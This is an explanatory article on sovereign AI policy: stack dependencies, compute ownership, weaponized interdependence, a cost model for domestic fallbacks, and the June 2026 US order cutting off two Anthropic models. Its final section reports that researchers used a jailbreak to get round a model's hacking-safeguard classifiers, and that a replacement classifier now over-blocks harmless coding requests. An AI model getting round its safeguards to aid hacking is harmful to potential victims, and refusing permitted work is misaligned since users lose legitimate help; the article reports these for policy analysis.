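# Sovereign AI programmes and whether nation states are the right unit for governing advanced AI

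## What does sovereign AI mean, and what would it take to control an AI system?

Sovereign AI is a state's ability to develop, run and regulate the artificial intelligence it relies on without another state or a foreign firm being able to stop it. States can have this ability to different degrees. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), by researchers at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), compares defining the term to trying to nail jelly to a wall. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, supply the models, chips and data centres that the rest of the world uses, and many governments now spend public money to depend on them less. Britain has backed a Sovereign AI Unit with £500 million. Chile and Taiwan are investing in their own open models, while France and Brazil are building up regulators, also in the name of sovereign AI. HAI collected these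 examples.

Others argue that the most capable systems create dangers that cross borders no matter what any one government owns, so an international body, or some network of states, regulators and firms, should have authority over them. The two camps are often answering different questions, since who should own AI capability is separate from who should make and enforce the rules for it. A government can have strong AI capability and still govern it badly, or the reverse. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how a model is made and where others can interrupt the process.

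### How developers make and serve a model

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set these strengths are called weights. During training, a computer runs many examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors, so nobody writes the model's abilities by hand. The result is a very large file of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

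The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides building an AI system into stages. Developers first gather and clean data, much of it from across the internet. They then pre-train the model, running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to give it a broad base of knowledge. Post-training prepares the model for use through chosen examples, human ratings of its answers, and tasks such as mathematics and coding where a program can check the result. This stage takes less computing than pre-training but much more human labour. Engineers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web search and filters for harmful requests. Using evidence from before December 2025, the experts estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Frontier models are the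 most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Running a finished model for users is called inference. Training is a large one-off cost, but inference costs grow with every question asked, and they have grown further since developers began building "reasoning" systems that work through many intermediate steps before answering. A government that acquired a first-rate model for free would still need a great deal of computing power every day to run it.

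Users can access a model in one of two ways. Usually the weights stay on the developer's machines, which receive users' requests and send back answers. The developer can then alter the model, refuse a customer, or obey a government that orders it to do so, which gives the host state, the one whose law binds the developer, power over users everywhere. Alternatively, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download this open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Nobody can recall it afterwards, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Much of the disagreement between national and international approaches to AI is about this irrevocability, which appeals to governments that fear being cut off and alarms those that fear what strangers might do with a dangerous model.

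Open weights do not end dependence either, because the developer may never release the next version, or may release it on worse terms. Singh and Sengupta (2025) add in *Sovereign AI* that a model that starts out under national control can gradually acquire foreign dependencies through updates, retraining and links to outside services, unless the country has people who can maintain and audit it. A developer can catch up cheaply through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. But the stronger model must already exist, so distillation alone cannot advance the frontier.

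### The AI stack

Engineers picture AI as a stack of layers, each depending on the one below. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, described a "five-layer cake" in the company's *'Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History'*, running from energy through chips, infrastructure and models to applications. Data deserves its own layer too, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds talent, capital, research, governance and security, which policy discussions tend to neglect.

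Energy is the bottom layer. A data centre needs steady electricity and cooling, so a country with a weak grid or little water will struggle to host one, however good its programmers are. For this reason, *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats physical infrastructure as the constraint that limits countries most. Chips are the next layer. American firms design most of the advanced ones, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. Export controls, which are laws requiring a government licence to send goods, software or technology abroad, restrict this layer the most.

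Data centres house the chips, and cloud companies rent out access to them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead that market, followed by Alibaba and Tencent. Chips and data centres are together called compute. The data layer includes the material used to train a model and the records the model later processes, such as tax files or medical scans. The models form the next layer. Applications, such as a benefits office's chatbot or a program that reads X-rays, form the top layer, the only one most citizens see.

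How quickly a country is harmed by losing a layer of its AI system depends on the layer. If a foreign developer withdraws a hosted model, everything built on it can stop the same day. A chip embargo leaves installed machines running, and the damage builds up as they age while rivals buy newer ones. A ministry that treats both as just "foreign dependence" will misjudge which one needs a fallback first.

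### From digital sovereignty to national AI programmes

The word "sovereignty" was applied to the internet before it was applied to AI. Early enthusiasts thought governments could not control the network, and governments set out to show that they could. In Canada, Indigenous nations had asserted rights over data about their own people by 1998. A Chinese government white paper of 2010 set out a doctrine of internet sovereignty, under which a state governs the internet within its borders and its residents' data is processed inside the country. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) traces this history up to the "sovereign clouds" now on sale in Europe.

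European governments saw digital sovereignty differently, as choice and agency for society as a whole, and pursued it through rules such as the EU's data protection law, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a joint report of the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels. Narrower terms developed at the same time. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) separates data sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction over personal and government data, from cloud sovereignty, which concerns where a service runs and who has access to it.

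According to Tanner and colleagues, AI shifted attention from content and data flows to dependence on the technology stack itself. National programmes followed. India committed roughly $1.14 billion to its IndiaAI Mission, Canada adopted a Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, and Saudi Arabia set up a state-backed company, Humain, to build Arabic-language models.

AI suppliers helped promote the idea of sovereign AI. Huang declared that "Every country needs sovereign AI," and Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* treats the line as part of an effort to sell sovereignty as a service. Yew and colleagues worry that private suppliers will define sovereignty on their own terms. The worry has some basis, because Stanford's researchers found in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* that packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI give buyers more control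 over infrastructure and data, but often shift buyers' dependence rather than remove it.

### Why the definitions conflict

Stanford HAI gives four reasons for the confusion over AI sovereignty. The first is that history, because AI sovereignty inherited terms whose meaning people had never agreed on. The others are that states and companies use "sovereignty" to mean different things, that its meaning changes from layer to layer, and that governments want it for purposes that can conflict. For example, a law keeping all data at home may strengthen the regulator but weaken the national laboratory by shutting out foreign research partners.

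Governments differ most over whether every component of the stack should be domestic, the "harder" notion of sovereignty, or whether a state can accept foreign components while keeping some leverage over them, the "softer" one. Stanford researchers think most countries cannot afford the hard version, and warn that the soft version can create a false sense of security because the vendor still has more leverage than the state.

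Tanner and colleagues treat sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about AI. They judge control of the full stack infeasible for almost any country and recommend "managed interdependence", in which countries map their dependencies at each layer, diversify suppliers, and insist on systems that let them switch between suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft give money to both institutes, which state that donations did not influence the findings. Readers may want to know about this funding because the recommendation involves continuing to buy from suppliers, but the argument from concentrated supply chains rests on its own evidence.

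CSET uses the term "partial sovereignty" and illustrates it with several countries. India pays for its own language models and datasets while relying on Nvidia's chips and American clouds. Singapore builds models for South-East Asian languages and treats its foreign ties as a strength. France comes closest to wanting the whole stack, but its leading developer, Mistral, is building data centres in partnership with Nvidia. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, gave the American government's definition in February 2026, when he told governments at a summit in India that they could have sovereign AI now by adopting the best of the American stack, as *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* recounts. On a strict reading of sovereignty, that is close to a contradiction, though a country that owns the machines outright and runs open-weight models on them would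 be harder to cut off than one that rents.

Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity, try to put the trade-offs into numbers. They divide sovereignty into four pillars: data (D), compute (C), models (M) and norms (N), the last meaning how far a system reflects local languages, values and priorities. Each pillar scores between 0 and 1, and spending raises the score with diminishing returns. The overall index is a weighted sum,

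S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N,

in which the four w's add up to 1 and express the government's priorities. A planner with a fixed budget should then spend on each pillar until the last dollar buys the same gain everywhere, and should open up to foreign partners until the extra benefit no longer exceeds the extra exposure.

This is useful for showing that extra spending on one pillar soon achieves little. It is a flawed measure of who can stop whom, because a sum lets strength in one pillar make up for the absence of another. If the pillars are weighted equally, a country with full marks for data and norms and none for compute or models scores 0.5, yet it cannot run a single model without foreign consent. Singh and Sengupta do link the pillars by adding a bonus to M when data and compute are both strong, and they note that model control is hard to achieve if either lags. But in their equation,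 enough direct spending on models brings M close to 1 with no compute at all. The weakest pillar matters more than the average to a government that fears being cut off, though the average may be enough for one that mainly wants a model fluent in its own languages.

### One data centre, three owners

These definitions can be hard to apply even to a single data centre. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, separates three levels of sovereignty over compute: the territory where the data centre sits, the nationality of the company that owns it, and the nationality of the chip vendor. A data centre outside Frankfurt, owned by Microsoft and filled with Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, would be German on the first level and American on the other two. If a German cloud firm owned it instead, it would be German on the first two levels, but the chips would still be foreign. ITPro's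 *So much for data sovereignty* reports the researchers' finding that if sovereignty requires both home territory and a home-owned operator, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify.

The levels correspond to different powers. Germany can send inspectors, apply its data protection law and, as a last resort, cut the electricity. The United States can order Microsoft to hand over records held in Frankfurt, because a state may claim jurisdiction over its own companies abroad as well as over what happens on its soil. It can also refuse to license the next shipment of chips. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) caution in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that a legal claim does not by itself give a state control. Several governments may claim jurisdiction over the same building, and which one prevails depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation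 and existing treaties.

Which level matters most depends on what a government fears. The location of the data centres matters most if it fears losing service in a crisis, the operator's nationality if it fears foreign access to files, and the chip vendor's nationality if it fears falling behind over a decade. Each remedy also has drawbacks. Hawkins and colleagues note that attracting data centres can make supply more secure but also use up energy, water and land.

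### Which kind of sovereignty is at stake

Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, distinguishes four senses of sovereignty. Interdependence sovereignty is a state's ability to control what crosses its borders. Domestic sovereignty is the structure of authority inside a state and that authority's ability to regulate behaviour there. Westphalian sovereignty, which Krasner later called Vattelian after the eighteenth-century jurist who helped frame the idea, is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's territory. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as an independent entity that can make treaties.

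Dependence on foreign AI most clearly affects interdependence sovereignty, because citizens' data leaves the country and the service is provided on terms set elsewhere. It also weakens domestic sovereignty, since a regulator that cannot examine a model on a foreign server will have trouble regulating its use at home. The effect on Westphalian sovereignty is harder to judge because it depends on who restricts access. A firm that leaves an unprofitable market takes away control without exercising authority over the country, whereas a foreign government that decides who in Frankfurt may use which model is exercising authority there.

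International legal sovereignty has little to do with AI, because a country with no advanced chips can sign treaties as validly as one with millions. Yew and colleagues do connect this kind of sovereignty with AI alliances, such as the playbook for small states that Singapore and Rwanda produced in 2024, and membership in such alliances may well give a country standing.

The power to sign treaties matters for international control of AI. Krasner gives the example of the European Union, whose members used treaties to set up courts and other bodies above themselves, choosing to give up some Westphalian sovereignty. States that signed a treaty placing frontier models under a common inspectorate would also give some up by choice. Krasner also denies that there was ever a golden age in which states enjoyed all four kinds of sovereignty at once. This should temper the complaints that AI is destroying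 a sovereignty states used to have and that an international authority would violate one they still have.

### Owning and governing

A state owns AI capability when it, or firms under its law, hold the compute, the weights and the skills to use them. It governs AI when it can set rules for developers and users and enforce them. The EU's AI Act sets rules for models that American companies build. Conversely, a ministry might pay for a national model but have no staff who can test it. Singh and Sengupta see a version of this risk in India, which they think may secure sovereign inputs without sovereign outcomes.

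Ownership and governance affect each other. García-Herrero and Dutta argue in *Programmable Sovereignty* (2026) that if rules have no fallback capacity behind them, whoever controls the compute or the models can ignore them when they matter most. They propose pooling a small amount of computing power, enough to make a threat to leave a supplier believable. This seems right for a country with few customers to offer, but governments that control access to a very large market can also threaten to shut the supplier out.

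Four tests help to decide whether a city regulator, a nation state, a bloc or a world body should govern AI. The first is whether its authority covers both the people who cause an effect and the people who bear it. The second is whether it can enforce its decisions against a developer or government that would prefer to ignore them. The third is whether it has the expertise to understand what it regulates, when most of the knowledge is held by a few companies. The fourth is whether the people affected can remove it or at least make it explain its decisions.

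Meeting one test can make another harder to meet. Widening an authority to cover everyone affected usually makes it less accountable to any particular voter, and an agency that hires its experts from the industry may find it harder to stand up to that industry. The results also depend on the task. A small democracy with a good regulator may be well placed to decide whether a hospital can let a chatbot advise patients. If the danger comes from how a foreign company trained the model behind the chatbot, the regulator is still accountable and may have the expertise, but the people it would need to command live under another state's law.

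## Why do governments want their own models, computing power and talent?

Most national programmes start as an attempt to depend less on foreign developers that the government cannot control. Ministers give quite different reasons for these programmes, and not all of the reasons require buying the same things. A country worried about foreign access to medical records needs computers that are subject to its own law, but the model running on them can be foreign. A country worried mainly about jobs may need neither its own model nor its own computers.

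Much of the reasoning comes from middle powers, states with significant economic or technical strength but no company at the AI frontier. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, argues that these states cannot avoid depending on American and Chinese technology but can gain more say over how they use it. Chatham House compared sixteen middle powers and the EU with the United States and China, and concluded that only the latter two are trying to dominate the frontier, while the others have more limited aims.

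### Keeping services running and records private

The continuity argument is that hospitals, power grids and emergency services will come to rely on AI, and a foreign developer or its host state can withdraw a hosted model. On this view, a state that doesn't want essential services to depend on someone else's consent needs a way to run the AI itself. Tanner and colleagues report that export controls have pushed governments towards this view, and that American threats over tariffs and Greenland have made even allies doubt the US as a supplier. A US order has since supported the premise that access can be withdrawn. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two of its models, and the order lasted 18 days, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026).

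That conclusion is imprecise, though, because "a way to run them itself" could mean an open-weight model on a ministry's own machines or a national laboratory that trains models from scratch, which have very different costs. A contract with a second foreign supplier might work nearly as well. Domestic systems also fail, and if the domestic system crashes more often than the foreign one is withdrawn, the hospital is worse off.

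The argument from jurisdiction is narrower. The CLOUD Act of 2018 gives the United States power over records that companies headquartered there hold abroad, as in the Frankfurt example. Many governments rent their cloud services from these companies. If a state must keep its citizens' records confidential from every foreign authority, it has to store them with a firm that none of those authorities can command. Chatham House notes that a Canadian government white paper warned of this risk in November 2025. Western governments have similar worries about China, which requires companies storing data there to give the state access.

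This is probably the strongest of the arguments, since it depends on a published statute and not on a forecast. But it justifies less spending than its advocates sometimes want, because a domestic operator can address the concern by running an open-weight model on its own machines, even if an American or Chinese company trained the model.

### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, offer a theory that supports both fears. They argue that the shape of global networks can let some states coerce others. Many scholars of international relations had thought that these networks made states depend on each other more or less mutually, so that coercion would hurt both sides. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most ties, because everyone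 else is there or because it is cheapest, and over time a few hubs carry most of the traffic. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, but a state with authority over a hub can collect the information that flows through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. In the 1970s the bank now called Citibank developed its own messaging system. European banks and American competitors worried about becoming dependent on it, so they founded SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels. By 2016 SWIFT served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and the United States and its allies, when they agreed, could use it to watch payments and cut others off. A shared AI provider that governments set up to avoid depending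 on one company might likewise become an instrument of a powerful state's policy.

The theory applies only where traffic must pass through a few hubs that are hard to avoid, a state has physical or legal jurisdiction over those hubs, and that state has domestic institutions capable of using its position. The internet met only some of these conditions when Farrell and Newman wrote. The United States could require internet companies to hand over information but had no institutions for ordering them to cut other countries off. Farrell and Newman also exclude ordinary commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure.

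Advanced chips fit the chokepoint half of the theory well, because they have few suppliers and the United States already has a system for controlling their export. The panopticon effect is weak for chips, since a company that sells a chip outright learns little about what the buyer computes with it. Hosted models allow both effects because every question a user asks passes through the developer's machines, and the June order showed that Washington had the legal means to restrict access.

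A state that hosts a major AI provider has little leverage over users of open-weight models, because a downloaded copy no longer depends on the provider. These models are also good enough to matter. Rohozinski recounts in *Sovereignty by Download* that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, which is free to download, briefly led one ranking of open-weight models in April 2026. A ministry can also change models without persuading anyone else to move, whereas a bank leaving SWIFT would have to persuade others. The model market is concentrated mostly because good models are expensive to build. The host state's leverage should therefore last as long as users need something the open models cannot do. That might be a long time for cyber defence, but open models might already be good enough for translating forms.

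Using a chokepoint also encourages others to build around it. Farrell and Newman mention that Germany tried to develop wireless communication in response to Britain's control of undersea cables. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which then fostered its own producers. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, treats that episode as a warning about fractured supply chains. It could equally encourage a government that wants domestic capacity, since South Korea now has less to fear from Japan. The United States is vulnerable too. Farrell argues in *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Programmable Mutter) that China's control of rare earths has led Washington to scale back its threats.

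### What a domestic fallback is worth

A fallback system works like insurance: the government pays every year for something it hopes not to use. Whether the price is fair depends on the yearly chance of a cut-off (p), its length in days (L), the loss per day without a fallback (D), and the share of that loss the fallback would prevent (s). The average yearly benefit is

B = p × L × D × s.

Suppose an imaginary country has a 5% chance each year of losing access to its foreign models. The cut-off would last 18 days, a figure taken from the June order; every other number is invented. Each day would cost the country $40 million. The fallback would prevent half of that loss and cost $60 million a year to maintain. Its expected benefit is 0.05 × 18 × $40 million × 0.5, or $18 million a year, which is less than a third of its cost. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their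 starting values.

| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cut-off in a year | 5% | 2% to 10% | $7.2m to $36m |
| Length of the cut-off | 18 days | 3 to 180 days | $3m to $180m |
| Loss per day | $40m | $20m to $80m | $9m to $36m |
| Share the fallback prevents | 50% | 25% to 75% | $9m to $27m |

The length of the cut-off has the widest range of any input, so it is the only one that can raise the benefit above $60 million on its own, which it does at 60 days. The benefit is calculated by multiplying the inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles it. Someone who put the yearly chance of an 18-day cut-off above one in six would therefore also buy the fallback.

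The length of an outage here means the time until users have a working substitute, which may be much shorter than the ban itself. If a ministry can move to another supplier within a month, a year-long ban does a month's damage. Long outages are likely only where every adequate supplier is subject to the same government, so arranging a second supplier under a different government may be a better first purchase than a national model. A cheaper, partial fallback can also be worth buying when a more ambitious one is not. If the ministry spends $10 million a year to keep an open-weight model ready on machines it already owns, and this prevents only 30% of the loss, the benefit is $10.8 million, slightly more than the cost.

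The formula leaves out some benefits of the fallback. People pay more for house insurance than they lose on average because they could not bear a large loss, and a government may feel the same about its power grid. Foreign governments may also be less inclined to try a cut-off if they know a fallback exists. However, an unused system tends to decay, and its engineers find other jobs.

### Growth, talent, language, defence and influence

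The economic argument for owning part of the AI industry is that AI will raise output in most industries and much of the profit will go to whoever owns the models and data centres, so a country that only buys AI will send that profit abroad. Vietnam wants to be among South-East Asia's top four countries for AI research and applications by 2030, and Germany's 2018 strategy called for AI "Made in Germany" or at least in Europe.

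However, a country can benefit from AI without owning the industry. A factory that uses a foreign model well keeps most of what it saves. Tanner and colleagues think applications are where most countries can realistically capture value, because giant companies dominate the layers below. Public money spent on those lower layers also tends to go abroad. India's programme, for example, relies heavily on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs in the quarter to October 2026, based on figures in Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

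Arguments about talent often begin with DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014 for around $500 million. Chatham House links the sale to a steady stream of researchers leaving for the United States. People who can build advanced AI can also adapt and inspect it. They go where pay is high and computing power is plentiful, so a state that wants their skills should supply both. But a researcher trained at public expense can still leave. DeepMind kept its headquarters in London, and Britain lost ownership of the company more completely than it lost the people. Many countries also lack staff who can use and regulate AI, and hiring them for hospitals and regulators costs far less than competing for researchers who can build the next frontier model.

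Singapore's case for public spending is about language. Developers train models mostly on English and Western text, so the models serve other languages less well and carry foreign assumptions. A commercial developer has little reason to fix this for a small market. Singapore built its SEA-LION models partly to avoid a "West Coast American bias". Taiwan built its TAIDE model partly as a counterweight to Chinese models, whose developers must follow "core socialist" values.

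The gap is real, but a government can often narrow it by training an existing open model further on local text. Foreign companies can do this too. Microsoft, for example, is extending its models to European languages with less digitised text. A nation's people may also not agree on what their "national values" are, and whoever picks the training text decides whose values the model learns.

The defence argument rests on premises that are hard to dispute. Armed forces will use AI to analyse intelligence, a foreign host could leak that intelligence or interfere remotely, and no military can accept this in its most sensitive work. But these premises do not show that a country needs a whole domestic industry. Chatham House judges fully homegrown AI unrealistic for Britain, whose action plan distinguishes computing power that the state owns or allocates, private computing power on British soil,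 and capacity abroad through partners. If a country sorted its military work in a similar way, by sensitivity, it might need only a small secure facility at home. A government should also weigh the risk of using a weaker model, since an army is vulnerable too if its home-built system is worse than its opponent's.

Finally, some governments hope that an AI industry will give them more say when states negotiate international rules. Tanner and colleagues find this motive especially among mid-sized powers and developing countries, which want to influence standards and access to computing power. This is the weakest of the arguments, because bargaining power comes from having something others cannot easily replace. The Netherlands has it because ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. A national chatbot that nobody abroad uses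 gives its government no comparable bargaining power, although engineers who understand frontier systems would make its negotiators harder to fool.

### Protectionism, waste and control at home

Governments can use "sovereignty" to justify shielding local companies from competition. A useful test from Tanner and colleagues is whether a policy builds domestic capacity while leaving the market open to challengers and compatible systems, or discriminates against foreign firms in favour of a national champion. A public data centre that runs anyone's model passes this test, but a rule reserving government contracts for one local developer fails it and still leaves ministries dependent on a single supplier.

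Duplicated spending is a more serious worry, because AI has large economies of scale. Two neighbours that each train a general model pay twice for much the same thing. They could pool the work, but that brings its own difficulties. ICTworks, a blog about technology in international development, contrasts the Canadian and Indian programmes, at $2 billion or less each, with the $690 billion that analysts expected the four largest American cloud companies to invest in 2026. Programmes of that size are unlikely to overtake those companies, but whether a small fallback works depends far more on the task it has to cover than on how its budget compares with theirs.

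The objection that should trouble democracies most is that a state controlling the model, the data centre and the records can use them for censorship and surveillance. Both Chatham House and Tanner and colleagues warn of this. Foreign hosting gives citizens a little accidental protection, because their government cannot easily change the answers of a model it does not run. Switching to a domestically run model removes that protection, although a foreign model may have another state's censorship built in. Possible remedies include publishing the weights so that outsiders can examine them, and requiring court approval before officials order changes. Countries without independent courts, where the danger is greatest, will have trouble with the second.

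### Nvidia's advocacy

Huang, the best-known advocate of sovereign AI, was then chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips used to build it. He called for every country to have sovereign AI at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 12 February 2024. According to Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, the company's own account of the event, the UAE's AI minister asked Huang what he would do as leader of a developing country. Huang stressed infrastructure and said, "It's not that costly, it is also not that hard." He said the first step would be to put the nation's language and cultural data into its own large language model. He added, "You cannot allow that to be done by other people," as quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Build sovereign AI infrastructure, Nvidia CEO advises countries* (2024).

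Nvidia has since edited its account, replacing "sovereign AI" with "AI adapted for each country", but it kept selling to governments. Tarre (2026), in *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments*, reported that in July 2026 the company offered them a five-part plan for national AI that included locally owned "AI factories", its term for data centres. In October Huang toured Europe with roughly $10 billion of investments, and Nvidia offered a "sovereign" package of its own chips and open-weight models. Basu (2026), in *I am giving you money!*, concluded that countries seeking independence might end up relying more than ever on one American company.

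ICTworks calls all this a sales channel, and it plainly is one, but that does not refute the arguments. The CLOUD Act exists regardless of what Nvidia sells, and a vendor can be right about a danger while profiting from the remedy. Nvidia's interest is a reason to distrust particular claims, especially the one about cost, and to look for remedies it leaves out. These include moving records to a domestic operator or writing a contract that permits a change of supplier, which may not require any new chips.

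Huang's advice on regulation deserves the same caution. In September 2026 he urged G20 governments to build data centres and avoid rules aimed at "theoretical harms", according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to build AI infrastructure* (2026). Following this advice would increase the amount of AI a country owns while reducing how much the country governs it.

### Four approaches and managed interdependence

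Chatham House sets out four ways for middle powers to gain some control without matching the superpowers. One is to specialise in a part of the supply chain that others need, as the Netherlands has with ASML. This gives a state leverage, but it takes large investments and a good guess about which parts will matter in ten years. Another is to align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has done by trading capital and energy for access to American technology. Alignment is quick, and a junior partner can try to get written guarantees, but it has little recourse if the superpower's priorities change.

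States can also pool money and negotiate as a bloc, which works best when they trust each other and face the same threats. The last option is to hedge by using suppliers from several countries alongside domestic systems where independence matters most. Japan, for example, relies on American chips and cloud services while paying for Japanese-language models for government use. Hedging requires engineers who can make incompatible systems work together, and it may make every supplier's government suspicious.

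Tanner and colleagues suggest that a government put their "managed interdependence" into practice by asking four questions about each layer of the AI stack: whether a disruption would hold up everything else, whether it can improve its position within three to five years, whether real alternatives exist, and how it can reduce the risk if it must stay dependent. A disruption in the supply of advanced chips would hold up everything else, and most countries have very few alternatives and can hardly improve their position in that time. They can still reduce the risk, for instance by buying ahead or avoiding software that runs on only one company's chips. A tax office's chatbot has plenty of alternatives, so a contract that lets the office take its data elsewhere may be enough.

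Both institutes reject full self-sufficiency, and hedging is close to managed interdependence. They differ on alignment, because committing to one superpower's technology means giving up much of the diversification that Tanner and colleagues want. A close ally may be less likely to be cut off, but if it is, it has nowhere else to turn and the outage could be long. A country that hedges may suffer more small interruptions but recover from each one sooner. Since the length of an outage mattered most in the insurance example, hedging looks better for a country that can afford the engineers, at least for services it cannot do without.

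Many countries cannot afford their own models, computing power and talent. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes smaller states still struggling to get American and Chinese firms to make commercial-grade AI available within their borders. Getting access is a more immediate problem for these states than losing it later.

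## What did the American cut-off of June 2026 show about depending on foreign models?

The American order of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic, a San Francisco company, is the best evidence so far on how a cut-off from foreign models works. Politicians in Britain and continental Europe, however, drew broader conclusions from it than it supports.

### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. The main ones are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). These partners belonged to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives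 selected organisations early access to Mythos models so that they can fix flaws in critical software before attackers find them.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving it to any "foreign person" anywhere (News Times, 2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond (Key, 2026).

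Under the order, Americans could have kept using both models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its older models kept running.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence rule for Mythos 5 on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number at more than 100 American companies and agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

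He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releasing future models, according to The Indian Express (2026). Washington kept some say over customers after the licence rule ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over when its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, would get Mythos 5 back.

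### Washington's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a copy of the letter reported in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, prompted the letter. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities.

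According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused. He also said the jailbreak enabled a working cyber weapon.

Anthropic thought the danger was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details and that the demonstration had found a few simple, already known flaws. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything if the government recalled every model with a jailbreak this narrow. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack.

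These tests greatly weaken the case for the order as a response to the Amazon report, since keeping Fable 5 from a Chinese spy achieves little if a Chinese model can do the same job. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they show only what this one jailbreak exposed. An official could reasonably fear that someone who had found one jailbreak would find another that gave access to the much stronger hacking abilities Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. Anthropic expects people to eventually find "universal" jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once.

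It is harder to explain why only one company received such a letter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities but faced no controls. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. None of this proves that the motive was political, and a foreign user such as a ministry in Paris would have lost the models whatever the motive was.

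To satisfy the US government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. An American company and American officials settled on this trade-off, and it now applies to customers in every country.

### Is remote access an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A rule in the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a company to get a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of goods or technology reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries. The department does this in a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public consultation.

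Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. The breadth of this one was unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), points out that the military-intelligence rule concerns named countries such as China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner in the world.

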